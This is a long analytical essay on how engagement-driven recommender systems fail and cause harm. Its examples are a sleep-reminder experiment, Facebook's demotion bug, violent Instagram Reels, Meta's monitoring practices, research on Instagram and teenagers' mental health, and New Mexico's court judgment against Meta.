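The tests also don't rule out a simpler explanation. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so if the reminder led people to stay up later and they kept doing so, they might have received more games and anime because the system recommends those at 3 a.m. Comparing the two groups' recommendations at the same hour would help settle this.

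Because users were assigned at random, there is little doubt that the campaign raised late-night use. The reason is less certain because the researchers could not inspect the system's estimates of users' tastes. They may have underestimated the effect, since treated and untreated users share parts of the same model and some of what it learned could have changed both groups' feeds. They studied one campaign on one platform and did not measure sleep or well-being. Some people may have enjoyed the extra videos, but that would hardly make the campaign a success, since the platform intended it to help them sleep.

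### Facebook's missing demotions

Facebook demotes posts from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation once outside fact-checkers have reviewed the posts. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed and found that the system was distributing these posts instead of suppressing them. They could not find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks but returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

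*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (The Verge, 2022) draws on an internal report about a failure in Facebook's ranking system. Engineers traced the failure to a software bug introduced in 2019, which had no noticeable effect for about two years. Views of posts from repeat offenders rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had just promised to stop recommending because of the invasion of Ukraine. Facebook gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The bug did not affect the removal of posts that clearly broke the rules.

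The report estimated that the failure had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This figure presumably covers all views the failure could have affected, because harmful posts did not make up half of what people saw. Neither the report nor the company gave the number of harmful posts people saw because of the failure.

The public learned of the problem from the leak, almost three weeks after the repair. Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, then confirmed that the company had found "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions". He said these coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics but had no meaningful long-term effect on them. Carpenter (2022) notes in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that Osborne also said only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for demotion, but gave no data.

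Osborne's description and the 30% figure could both be accurate. Suppose repeat offenders normally account for 0.2% of views. A 30% increase would raise their share to 0.26%, which would barely change Facebook's overall figures. But if the News Feed showed ten billion posts a day, these accounts would still get six million more views every day.

### Violent videos in Instagram Reels

On 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world found their Reels feeds full of videos of people being beaten, shot or killed. Some had set Instagram's Sensitive Content Control to its strictest level, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025). CBS News interviewed a 19-year-old who quickly scrolled past a video of a brutal fight and was then shown worse ones. A school counsellor in Utah said some fourth graders, typically aged nine or ten, were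 joking that day about what they had seen.

Meta apologised on 27 February and said it had fixed "an error" that recommended videos it should not have. Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* dates the first complaints to Tuesday 25 February, while other reports begin on the Wednesday. The fault therefore seems to have lasted a day or two. Users posted publicly about the problem, and it is unclear whether Meta's own monitoring had already detected it. Meta gave no details of what had gone wrong, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*.

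The number of people affected is also unknown. The Korea Times' *Meta fixes error that flooded Instagram Reels with violent videos* (2025) describes the problem as worldwide. PetaPixel reports that some of the videos had millions of views, but Instagram declined to reveal the full scale. Some of those views may predate the fault.

Matthew Furman, a student who ran more than 40 pages of graphic videos, told CBS News that his posts from months earlier had suddenly gone viral. He estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers in a day. He thought that Instagram had changed its algorithm and that his videos spread furthest because they always had "the highest retention and engagement". This was a guess, since he could not see the system, but it is consistent with a filter failing while the system kept ranking videos by engagement.

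The repair did not end such recommendations. Between February and April 2025, CBS News found more than 600 Instagram accounts posting real violence. The "suggested for you" feature recommended over 300 accounts with posts that Instagram's system had flagged as sensitive. The sensitivity control works only on flagged posts, and reporters found flagged videos next to nearly identical ones without a warning. A user who saw a killing on Instagram in March could not have known whether the February fault had returned or Instagram was working normally.

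### How the failures differ

Sometimes a model predicts badly. Meta gives the example of a golf fan who dislikes cooking but is shown cooking videos. The app still responds normally, so checking for crashes doesn't reveal the problem, and Meta's engineers acknowledge that poor rankings on Instagram used to go unnoticed. Bad predictions usually just make the feed dull, but they can be dangerous if the model is supposed to recognise self-harm.

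Facebook knew which accounts repeatedly shared misinformation but failed to act on that knowledge, so its predictions may not have been at fault. Other safeguards fail because companies don't maintain them. Horwitz reported for Reuters in September 2025 that Meta's safety staff had warned that the company was not maintaining its systems for detecting eating-disorder and self-harm content. Instagram therefore could not reliably keep such posts out of teenagers' recommendations, which Meta had promised to do. Advocacy groups also tested 47 of Instagram's safety features and judged only eight fully effective. Meta called their report misleading and said that teenagers with its protections saw sensitive content less often.

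The sleep campaign involved neither problem. Engineers checking it would have found that the bonus applied to the right people at the right hours. If Luo and colleagues are right, the recommender's predictions even improved. The harm came about because the recommender treated responses to a health message as ordinary evidence of taste, and those responses then entered the feedback loop.

Meta has not disclosed what caused the Reels fault. Videos that were ineligible for recommendation suddenly appeared, which suggests that a filter failed, but a faulty classifier could have produced the same result.

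### Testing changes before everyone gets them

Engineers can test some changes without showing them to users. Instagram has a tool that runs a proposed ranking on past data to estimate its effects, partly to avoid giving people bad experiences in live tests.

The main protection when changes go live is to release them in stages. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), the engineers Ishwari Aghav and Joe Romano explain why this matters for settings, which control features and models without code changes. A new setting, including a faulty one, can reach all of Meta's servers in five seconds. Meta therefore tries many settings on a small group of servers for 10 to 15 minutes, then in one region for another ten, before releasing them everywhere. Slower rollouts take a couple of hours. If automated checks find a problem, engineers roll back to the previous setting.

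The checks raise false alarms, so people may dismiss a real one. In one case, a new setting crashed the servers that received it, and someone kept retrying it. A second system compared the attempts, detected that the failures were not random and warned the person to stop. Romano says this prevented a major outage.

Staged release works best when a fault appears quickly. Facebook's demotion bug had no noticeable effect for two years, so a test lasting hours would probably have missed it. Romano describes a smaller version of the same problem. Some programs read a setting only when they start up, so a bad setting can pass its test and cause trouble much later, when the program restarts. Meta now forces some services to restart during testing.

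Monitoring is needed to catch problems that testing misses. Meta monitors Instagram's more than 1,000 models by tracking calibration, which is the predicted rate of an action divided by the actual rate. If a model predicts that people will like 5% of videos and they like 4%, its calibration is 1.25. Meta also measures how well each model separates videos that people will like from those they won't. If either measure leaves its normal range for any of a model's predictions, Meta classes the model as unstable and can alert an engineer. Meta (2024) describes similar monitoring for its advertising system, where the company also checks the features and training data behind each prediction.

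After an incident, Meta's engineers review how they detected it, who responded and how to prevent another. They avoid blaming individuals, because people who expect blame may hide problems. Jack Li, who led reliability work on Reels, says in DX's *How Instagram Reels manages reliability* that his group reviewed about three incidents a week and looked for systems that kept breaking. When the group couldn't review everything, it chose recent incidents over old ones.

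Rollback would have worked less well for the sleep campaign, where late-night use stayed high for at least eight weeks after the platform removed the bonus. If the recommender had learned from people's responses to the reminders, engineers would have needed to restore an older model or exclude those responses from its training data. Luo and colleagues did not test either remedy, but they recommend longer trials, because a short one measures how users react to a change but may end before the system has adapted to their reactions.

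### When the engagement figures look healthy

Li says that his team treated a sudden fall in engagement as a last safety net. If people suddenly stop tapping a button, it may be broken, even if no other alarm has gone off. This makes sense for ordinary faults. But Zuckerberg observed that posts close to breaking the rules attract more engagement, so engagement may rise when a safety filter fails, and an alarm that responds only to falls would miss the failure.

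Calibration can also look normal when a safeguard fails. Suppose a model predicts that 8% of viewers will watch a violent video to the end, and 8% do. A separate rule should have kept the video out of the feed, but Meta's stability measure would not detect that the rule had failed. In the sleep campaign, a company that looked only at its usual measures would have seen the 2.18% rise in use and might have launched the reminders for everyone.

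Monitoring priorities can add to the problem. Instagram gives a model the closest monitoring only if its team shows that it contributes meaningfully to "critical business metrics". A model that keeps people watching can meet that standard more easily than one that hides gore. Meta may monitor its safety systems separately, but it does not mention this in its account of the 1,000 models.

A company can instead measure the safeguard directly. Facebook's engineers discovered their fault because misinformation increased, but a daily count of views on posts marked for demotion could also reveal such a fault. Engineers can also check that a safeguard responds when it should. According to Horwitz, the advocacy groups sent harassing phrases from Meta's own press release about a message filter, and the filter did not activate. Meta could run that test automatically every day. A filter can pass such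 tests with familiar phrases and still miss new ones. Reuters found that Instagram blocked a teenager's search for "skinny thighs" but returned anorexia-related content when the reporter removed the space.

### What a company owes people exposed to a fault

A company's first duty is to limit users' exposure, even before it understands the cause. Facebook's engineers took five months to find the cause, but fact-checkers had already identified the accounts involved. The company could have stopped recommending those accounts until the demotions worked again. This would also have reduced the reach of their harmless posts, which seems acceptable for a few weeks but is harder to defend for longer. The published reports do not mention whether Facebook considered this.

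A company should also tell people what happened when its ranking system fails. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that bugs in such a large system are "inevitable and understandable", but asked how the public would know about them. Meta confirmed the Facebook fault after a leak and apologised for the Reels fault after users complained. Facebook officials have worried that explaining demotion in detail would help people evade it. That is a reasonable argument for not disclosing how the system identifies posts, but a much weaker one for withholding the dates of a fault, the kinds of content involved and the number of people affected once engineers have fixed it.

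Notifying each affected user is more complicated. A correction could help someone who saw false medical advice, but someone who saw a killing may not want to be reminded of it. Joanne Lloyd, a researcher at the University of Wolverhampton, told CBS News that such videos seemed to most distress people who had not gone looking for them. A general notice with an offer of support might serve these viewers better than an individual message, though parents of young children have a strong claim to be told directly.

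Some effects of a fault outlast its repair. If Furman's estimate is right, about 200,000 people began following pages of graphic violence during the Reels fault, and they could still see those pages afterwards. The experiment on X suggested that follows can preserve an algorithm's influence in the same way. Instagram could ask people whether they want to keep the accounts they followed that day. It could also delete that day's views from the data used to make their recommendations. Deleting the views automatically seems right for people who had chosen the strictest setting, since they had already said they did not want such videos.

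How much blame a company deserves depends on what it knew and promised. Nobody can prevent every bug, and blameless reviews help engineers report them. But protecting engineers from blame does not excuse the company, particularly if its staff had warned that a safeguard wasn't working. Carpenter doubts that regulators could supervise systems as complex as Facebook's and would rather make the companies smaller. A smaller platform would expose fewer people to each fault, though it might have fewer engineers to find it. Outside testing is a more direct remedy. AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* describes a proposed settlement that would have an independent auditor regularly check whether Meta's required safety features work.

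The Chinese platform had less reason to expect harm when its campaign began, because a friendly reminder to sleep sounds safe. Once it had the results, it could no longer present the same campaign as a health measure unless it changed how the recommender used the responses. Luo and colleagues point out that companies could also run such campaigns to find out what else would keep people watching, which they acknowledge conflicts with the original purpose.

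## Instagram and teenagers: the evidence of harm

Meta's researchers also reported in August 2022 that 7.4% of Instagram's weekly teenage users were on the app at times that probably reduced their sleep. The figure became public because New Mexico sued Meta over harm to children. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cited it alongside other internal research in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people.

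People use this research to support three different claims: that social media harms some teenagers, that Instagram does, and that Instagram's ranking does. The evidence is strongest for social media in general and weakest for ranking.

### What Meta's researchers measured

The August 2022 presentation, "Late Night Use", also reported that 18.3% of weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Both figures measure behaviour, so they don't show how many of these teenagers were unwell, or whether someone scrolling at 3 a.m. would otherwise have been asleep.

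An earlier presentation, "Teen Fundamentals" from May 2020, combined neuroscience with nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies. It described the teenage brain as about 80% mature and placed the remaining 20% in the frontal cortex, which handles judgement, planning and foresight. It warned that teenagers were "very vulnerable" because they had an appetite for emotion, novelty and reward without a mature frontal cortex to set limits. It also called approval and acceptance "huge rewards for teens" and included a graphic in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions and less time spent. This gave Meta reason to doubt that teenagers' return visits showed they were benefiting, although none of it measures harm.

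The June 2023 presentation "Youth Well-being" reported that younger users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives, and that teenagers had worse "integrity experiences" (Meta's term for encounters with harmful content and behaviour) than adults. It also included the statement "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", which describes how the ranking score worked but does not show its effect on users. Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, told the court that Meta could give well-being more weight, ask users more often what they value, and evaluate changes over longer periods than it does in its usual short experiments.

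*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) describes a Meta study of teenagers in six countries. A third of the girls reported that Instagram worsened their problems with body image, and 22% reported an improvement. In another Meta survey, led by Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and 28% had witnessed bullying.

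Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, of New York University, campaign for stricter limits and say they are "making the case for the prosecution". They know of no researcher who disputes that millions of adolescents experience direct harms such as these every year. Researchers disagree mostly about depression and anxiety, which have many other causes.

### Posts about bodies and eating

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then manually reviewed a sample of the content those teenagers had seen over three months. According to Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (2025), the researchers classed posts as "eating disorder adjacent" if they prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged body types, or concerned disordered eating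 or negative body image. Instagram's rules allow such posts.

For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, these posts made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others. The first group also saw about twice as much content that Meta classes as mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty or suffering (27% against 13.6%).

The researchers wrote that they could not tell whether such posts made teenagers feel bad or whether teenagers who already felt bad were looking for them. Both could be true. A girl who is unhappy with her body might pause on a few posts about dieting, and the ranking system might treat the pauses as interest and show her dozens more. Her unhappiness would have come first, but the extra posts could still have made it worse. To find out, Meta would need to separate the posts teenagers searched for from those it recommended, and track how they felt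 before and after seeing each kind.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making the platform safer. Duan Zhiheng (段智恆) reports for the Taiwanese news site cnyes that Stone also pointed to Meta's plan to align what teenagers see with the PG-13 film rating.

*Scary Feeds*, a report by the advocacy group Accountable Tech, describes a two-week test of five new Teen Accounts with the default protections switched on. Instagram recommended body-image and disordered-eating content to four of them. A test of five accounts run by campaigners cannot show how common such recommendations are, and it measured exposure to the content rather than illness.

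### Surveys and follow-up studies

Most research on social media and depression compares heavy users with light users. In a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. For girls, the ratio was 2.65, similar to that for victims of online harassment (2.56).

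Average effects across all users look much smaller. Science News' *Social media harms teens’ mental health, mounting evidence shows. What now?* cites a 2019 analysis of more than 355,000 teenagers by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. They found that digital technology use was associated with slightly lower well-being, and noted that researchers had found a similar association for eating potatoes.

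Jeff Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that this measure combines very different outcomes. A teenager can become more anxious and also feel closer to her friends, and the two may cancel out in an overall score. In the same analysis, the correlation was 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression. These correlations are still modest, since social media use would account for about 3% of the variation in anxiety and 2% in depression. But a correlation is measured across the whole sample, so it can be low even if the heaviest users face twice the risk.

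These comparisons also don't show whether heavy use or poor mental health came first. The After Babel article *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* sets out Haidt's view that social pressure and addictive design draw some teenagers, especially girls, into heavy use, which harms them through social comparison, perfectionism and the spread of emotions between friends. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, argues that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently.

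Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, which can help show whether social media use comes before depression or after it. UCSF's *Yes, Social Media Might Be Making Kids Depressed* (2025) describes one that followed nearly 12,000 American children from age 9 or 10 to age 12 or 13. Jason Nagata and his colleagues compared each child with the same child at other ages, so fixed differences between children, such as where they grew up, could not explain the results. They concluded that social media may contribute to depressive symptoms. According to Haidt and Rausch, increases in use came before increases in depression, and other researchers using the same data found that earlier disorders did not predict later use.

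Cheng and Humphrey (2026), however, report in *New large study finds little evidence* that their research does not support a simple story in which social media and gaming cause teenagers' poor mental health.

Following one child over time cannot rule out every other explanation. If a girl falls out with her friends at 12, she may become unhappy and also spend more time on her phone, and the data will link the two. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods with a randomised experiment on the same platforms. Comparing different people and comparing the same person over time both gave biased answers, sometimes in the wrong direction. The participants were adults, but there is no obvious reason why the methods would work better for children.

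### What happens when people quit

The experiment took place before the 2020 American election. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but independent academics had the final say over the analysis. The experiment began with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all aged 18 or over. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

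Leaving Facebook for the longer period improved a combined index of these feelings by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was statistically significant on its own, but not after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it heavily.

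These effects are small. The average effect for Instagram would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to between the 51st and 52nd, and is about 15% as large as the average benefit of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

Smartphone tracking showed that people who left Instagram spent the time they saved on other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, not with sleep or seeing friends. If those apps do similar harm, the result understates the effect of social media as a whole. It is still useful evidence about Instagram in particular, because people felt slightly better when they replaced it with other apps.

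Smaller trials have found larger effects. Haidt and Rausch cite a meta-analysis of 32 trials, with 5,544 participants, in which cutting back on social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175, while longer breaks made them feel better, by 0.156. People may miss an app at first and benefit later, but a pattern found in a reanalysis is weaker evidence than one that researchers predicted.

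In 2020, Meta ran its own deactivation study, called Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. According to internal documents quoted in The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results, saying the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. One employee reportedly compared this to tobacco companies not disclosing what they knew about cigarettes.

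Stone replied, according to Fast Company, that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who think Facebook is bad for them expect to feel better without it, and may therefore report that they do. This is a serious problem for a one-week study that relies on how people say they feel, and for many of the smaller trials. It is less of a problem for Allcott and colleagues, because their comparison group also quit for a week. Expectation effects were a good reason to distrust the Mercury result and to run a better study. Meta's researchers were helping to run one on adults that same autumn.

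Evidence from younger people is more limited. Haidt and Rausch describe a trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, in which limiting social media to an hour a day for three weeks reduced depression and anxiety. Twenge (2026), in *The impact of smartphones, social media, and school laptops*, cites a Danish trial in which children and teenagers had fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties after their families severely cut their screen time for two weeks. However, the families cut back on screens in general, not just social media.

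All these trials also measure what happens when one person quits while her friends stay. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students wanted $47 on average to give up Instagram for a month, but would have paid to give it up if most other students on campus did too. A teenager who quits alone may lose touch with her friends, so an individual trial could underestimate the benefit of a whole school quitting.

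### From effect sizes to numbers of children

For the New Mexico trial, Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, estimated how many of the state's children had problems they would not have had without social media. He analysed a 2023 survey of middle and high school students, adjusted for other causes that the survey covered, and drew on published studies. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, he concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern because of social media, and that these children made up 21% of all those with such a concern.

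| Problem | Share of cases Ward attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating (middle school only) | 40% |

The usual formula for a share of this kind is:

share = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of children exposed and RR is the factor by which exposure multiplies their risk. Suppose half of all children use social media heavily, and this multiplies their risk of depression by 1.7. The share is then 0.35/1.35, or 26%. But if half of the extra risk comes from something else, such as heavy users having already been lonelier, RR falls to 1.35 and the share to 15%. An estimate like Ward's therefore depends on how completely the researcher has accounted for other causes, and a researcher using survey data can adjust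 only for those the survey covered. Justin McCrary, an expert witness for Meta, criticised the analysis. The court considered McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and found Ward's conclusions reasonable.

Ward's figures are compatible with the experimental results, though they sound much more alarming. Suppose depression scores follow a bell curve, and the 20% of teenagers with the highest scores count as depressed. If everyone's score fell by 0.19 standard deviations, the average effect on depression in the 32 trials, the proportion would drop to about 15%, eliminating a quarter of the cases. A fall of 0.111 would eliminate about 15% of cases, and a fall of 0.041 about 6%. A barely noticeable effect on each person can therefore add thousands of cases across a state. This calculation assumes that everyone benefits equally and that results from trial volunteers also apply to 12-year-olds.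 There is little evidence for either assumption.

### Twenge and her critics

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, told the court that social media is a "substantial contributing factor" in depression, anxiety, self-harm and suicide among teenagers. Her argument starts from national trends. She testified to the US Senate in January 2026 that clinical-level depression among American teenagers had doubled by 2019, and that emergency admissions for self-harm had quadrupled among girls aged 10 to 14. These increases began around 2012, when the economy was improving and smartphones and social media were spreading. Depression, self-harm and suicide rose most among 10- to 15-year-olds, the group in which the link between social media and low life satisfaction also tends to be strongest. She recommends a minimum age of 16 for social media.

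Many other things also changed after 2012, which weakens this argument. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, reviewed the research in a report that both sides have used. The report lists gun violence, climate change, parental attitudes, social unrest, poverty, inequity and isolation as other proposed explanations, and it did not conclude that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population. Mark Zuckerberg cited it in his defence before the Senate. Haidt and Rausch respond that it relied prominently on Hancock's 0.01 correlation, which hides the larger ones for anxiety and depression. Their objection is fair, but the larger correlations still aren't evidence that social media causes anxiety or depression.

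Three expert witnesses for Meta testified that studies have not definitively established that social media causes mental health problems. The court found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including what doctors and teachers had observed. Part of this disagreement is about how much proof is needed. A scientist can reasonably decline to call something a cause until experiments agree. Haidt and Rausch ask only whether harm is more likely than not, as an American civil court does, and they justify this lower standard by arguing that teenagers would lose little by waiting until 16 to use social media. Many teenagers might disagree, since 74% in a survey they cite said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel accepted or supported.

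Some sceptics accept that social media causes serious harm but think it is concentrated in a few people. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite significant impairment, but does not think it fits the vast majority of users. Meta's 18.3% includes anyone whose behaviour Meta associated with problematic use, so it is not a count of addicts. Nesi also argues that keeping the word for the worst cases strengthens the case against platforms by keeping attention on their design.

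An average effect does not show whether the harm is spread thinly or concentrated. An effect of 0.04 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that one person in 25 feels worse by a full standard deviation and nobody else is affected. Allcott and colleagues found that people who had been unhappier at the start did not benefit significantly more from quitting. The effect was larger for young women, however, which is a sign of some concentration.

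### How much of the evidence concerns Instagram

American teenagers spend nearly five hours a day on social media, according to Haidt and Rausch, including about two hours on YouTube, one and a half on TikTok and only about one on Instagram. Research on heavy social media users is therefore mostly about apps other than Instagram. The New Mexico court acknowledged that Meta shares responsibility with the owners of those apps.

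| Evidence | Ages | What differed | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| British survey | 14 | Hours on social media | Whether heavy users are more often depressed |
| Nagata's follow-up | 9 to 13 | Each child's use over time | Whether changes in social media use and depression go together |
| Ward's estimate | 11 to 17 | Exposure to social media | How many cases social media causes, if the adjustments are right |
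| Allcott and colleagues | 18 and over | Access to Instagram or Facebook, at random | Whether either platform affects adults' mood |
| Meta's body-image study | Teenagers | How users felt after Instagram | Whether vulnerable users see different posts |

Only the experiment by Allcott and colleagues shows a causal effect of Instagram itself, and it included nobody under 18. The case that Instagram contributes to depression in younger teenagers rests on assuming that the result for women aged 18 to 24 also applies to them, and on what teenagers report. Young people's reports do distinguish between platforms. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 27 that Haidt and Rausch ran with the Harris Poll, 34% wished Instagram had never existed, compared with 47% for TikTok and 15% for YouTube. It is reasonable to think that Instagram harms some teenagers' mental health, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

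### Testing the ranking itself

Deactivation removes everything on Instagram at once, including messages, notifications, other people's photographs and the ranked feed. An internal Meta report from 2018 described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like", so any of these features could explain why people feel better after leaving. Social media can also do harm without a ranked feed. A study by Luca Braghieri and colleagues, which Allcott and colleagues cite, found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed.

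The clearest evidence against Meta's recommendations concerns teenagers' contact with adults, not depression. An internal assessment of Instagram from June 2019, quoted by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, found that 26% of the people the company recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020, a Meta employee wrote that People You May Know, a feature that suggests accounts, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. The recommender played a direct role in these connections, although some of the adults might have found children in other ways.

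Existing ranking experiments provide little evidence about Instagram's effects on teenagers' depression and body image. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant effect on well-being, but it did not include Instagram. Harvard's Shorenstein Center describes Project Daisy, in which Meta changed a single feature, making like counts less visible to reduce teenagers' stress and anxiety about them. A test of Instagram's ranking would likewise need to change only the ranking.

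Meta could randomly assign teenagers, with their own and their parents' consent, to one of two feeds. One would keep the current ranking score, and the other would give less weight to predicted engagement and more to survey answers and predicted harm. Notifications, messages and like counts would be identical. Researchers would measure sleep and depressive symptoms at the start and after several months, and would check by hand a sample of what each teenager saw. They would not tell participants which feed they had, so expectation effects would be much weaker than in a deactivation study. Assigning whole schools would also show what happens when friends' feeds change together.

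A narrower version could test whether Instagram's ranking contributes to poor body image, a question Meta's body-image study left open. Among teenagers who often feel bad about their bodies after using Instagram, Meta could demote body-focused posts for a random half. If that half then felt better than the rest, the ranking had been contributing to the problem, even if the teenagers had first sought out such posts themselves.

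Either trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the number of people needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect size in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 would take about 1,600 teenagers per group, and an effect of 0.05 about 6,400. Leaving Instagram altogether improved young women's mood by only about 0.11, and changing the ranking alone would probably do less, so it is safer to plan for 6,400. Assigning whole schools to each group, rather than individual teenagers, would require even more. Meta has tested a ranking change on more than 10 million Reels users, so sample size is not the obstacle. A trial of teenagers' mental health would need independent ethical review, but nobody in it would have to see more harmful posts than they do now.

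## What American courts have required of Meta

American courts have had to judge Instagram without an experiment testing its ranking system. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the state's First Judicial District Court heard the case in two stages in 2026. In March, a jury decided whether Meta had misled young users. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, decided whether Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance and what the company must do about it. He found that Meta had designed the platforms to maximise engagement in ways that harm teenagers. He ordered the company to pay $567 million but did not order any change to the design of its algorithms.

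### A penalty for misleading young users

The jury applied New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which covers what a company tells its customers. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms but would have stayed away if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They found 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Instagram had about 180,000 users aged 13 to 17 in the state in an average month between 2018 and 2024. The jury's figure is about 42% of that average, though more than 180,000 teenagers must have used Instagram over the whole period.

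Meta said it would appeal, according to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). Its lawyers argued that the company discloses risks and tries to remove harmful content, but admitted that some gets through. The disclosures did not persuade Biedscheid. Meta publishes reports on how much content breaks its rules, but its home page had no direct link to their section. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, said the reports reflect what Meta detects, which may be much less than what teenagers see.

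A company could comply with this part of the law by warning people clearly, without changing its ranking. The public nuisance claim went further because it concerned the harm itself.

### Harm that spreads beyond the app

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone, such as the right to clean air. The New Mexico courts have illustrated this with a polluted stream. If the pollution only stops 50 or 100 landowners from using the water on their land, each has a private complaint, but if it kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish, it is a public nuisance.

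Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, hoping to limit what the court could order. It argued that a judge may make a factory stop its emissions and repair the damage, but may not demolish it or take over production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and adverts as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution. The harm was public because it spread to schools, hospitals and the police. One assistant principal, for example, described a pupil who hid in the bathroom instead of going to class because someone was exploiting her online.

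Meta pointed out that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, and that other factors such as poverty and violence affect their mental health. Biedscheid relied on a California lead paint case, in which each manufacturer was liable if it had been a substantial factor in the harm, even though others had contributed. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, highlights his use of the "eggshell" rule to address the other causes. Under this rule, someone who injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the whole injury. The rule answers the objection that New Mexico's teenagers were already vulnerable, but it still requires proof that Meta made them worse, and most of the causal evidence concerns social media in general.

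### Why Section 230 did not end the case

Meta also claimed immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what somebody else posts. If a Facebook user posts a libel, the victim can usually sue the user but not Meta. The dispute was over whether the claims treated Meta as a publisher or speaker, which depends on the source of the duty Meta allegedly broke. If the duty comes from being a publisher, the claim fails.

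Biedscheid found no binding precedent close to the case, so he drew on three decisions from elsewhere:

- In *Lemmon v. Snap*, a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat "Speed Filter" that, together with the app's rewards, encouraged dangerous behaviour.
- In a 2025 case against TikTok, Nevada's supreme court allowed a claim that the app's features were addictive by design. The state's claim rested on a duty to provide a reasonably safe app, and not on any failure to edit or remove posts.
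- In *Anderson v. TikTok*, another federal appeals court allowed claims over a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had promoted to a ten-year-old, who died copying it. The judges treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 does not cover.

New Mexico was likewise suing over features that Meta had designed, Biedscheid concluded, so Section 230 did not bar its claim.

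### The fund and the new rules for teenagers

The $567 million is separate from the jury's penalty and brings the total to $942 million. It goes into a fund to repair the harm, with $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and the rest mostly for prevention and referrals. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme. Biedscheid cut it to five years because a longer one would treat harm that does not exist yet, and he reduced the amount to reflect other companies' share of the blame. He also refused to make Meta pay for new clinics.

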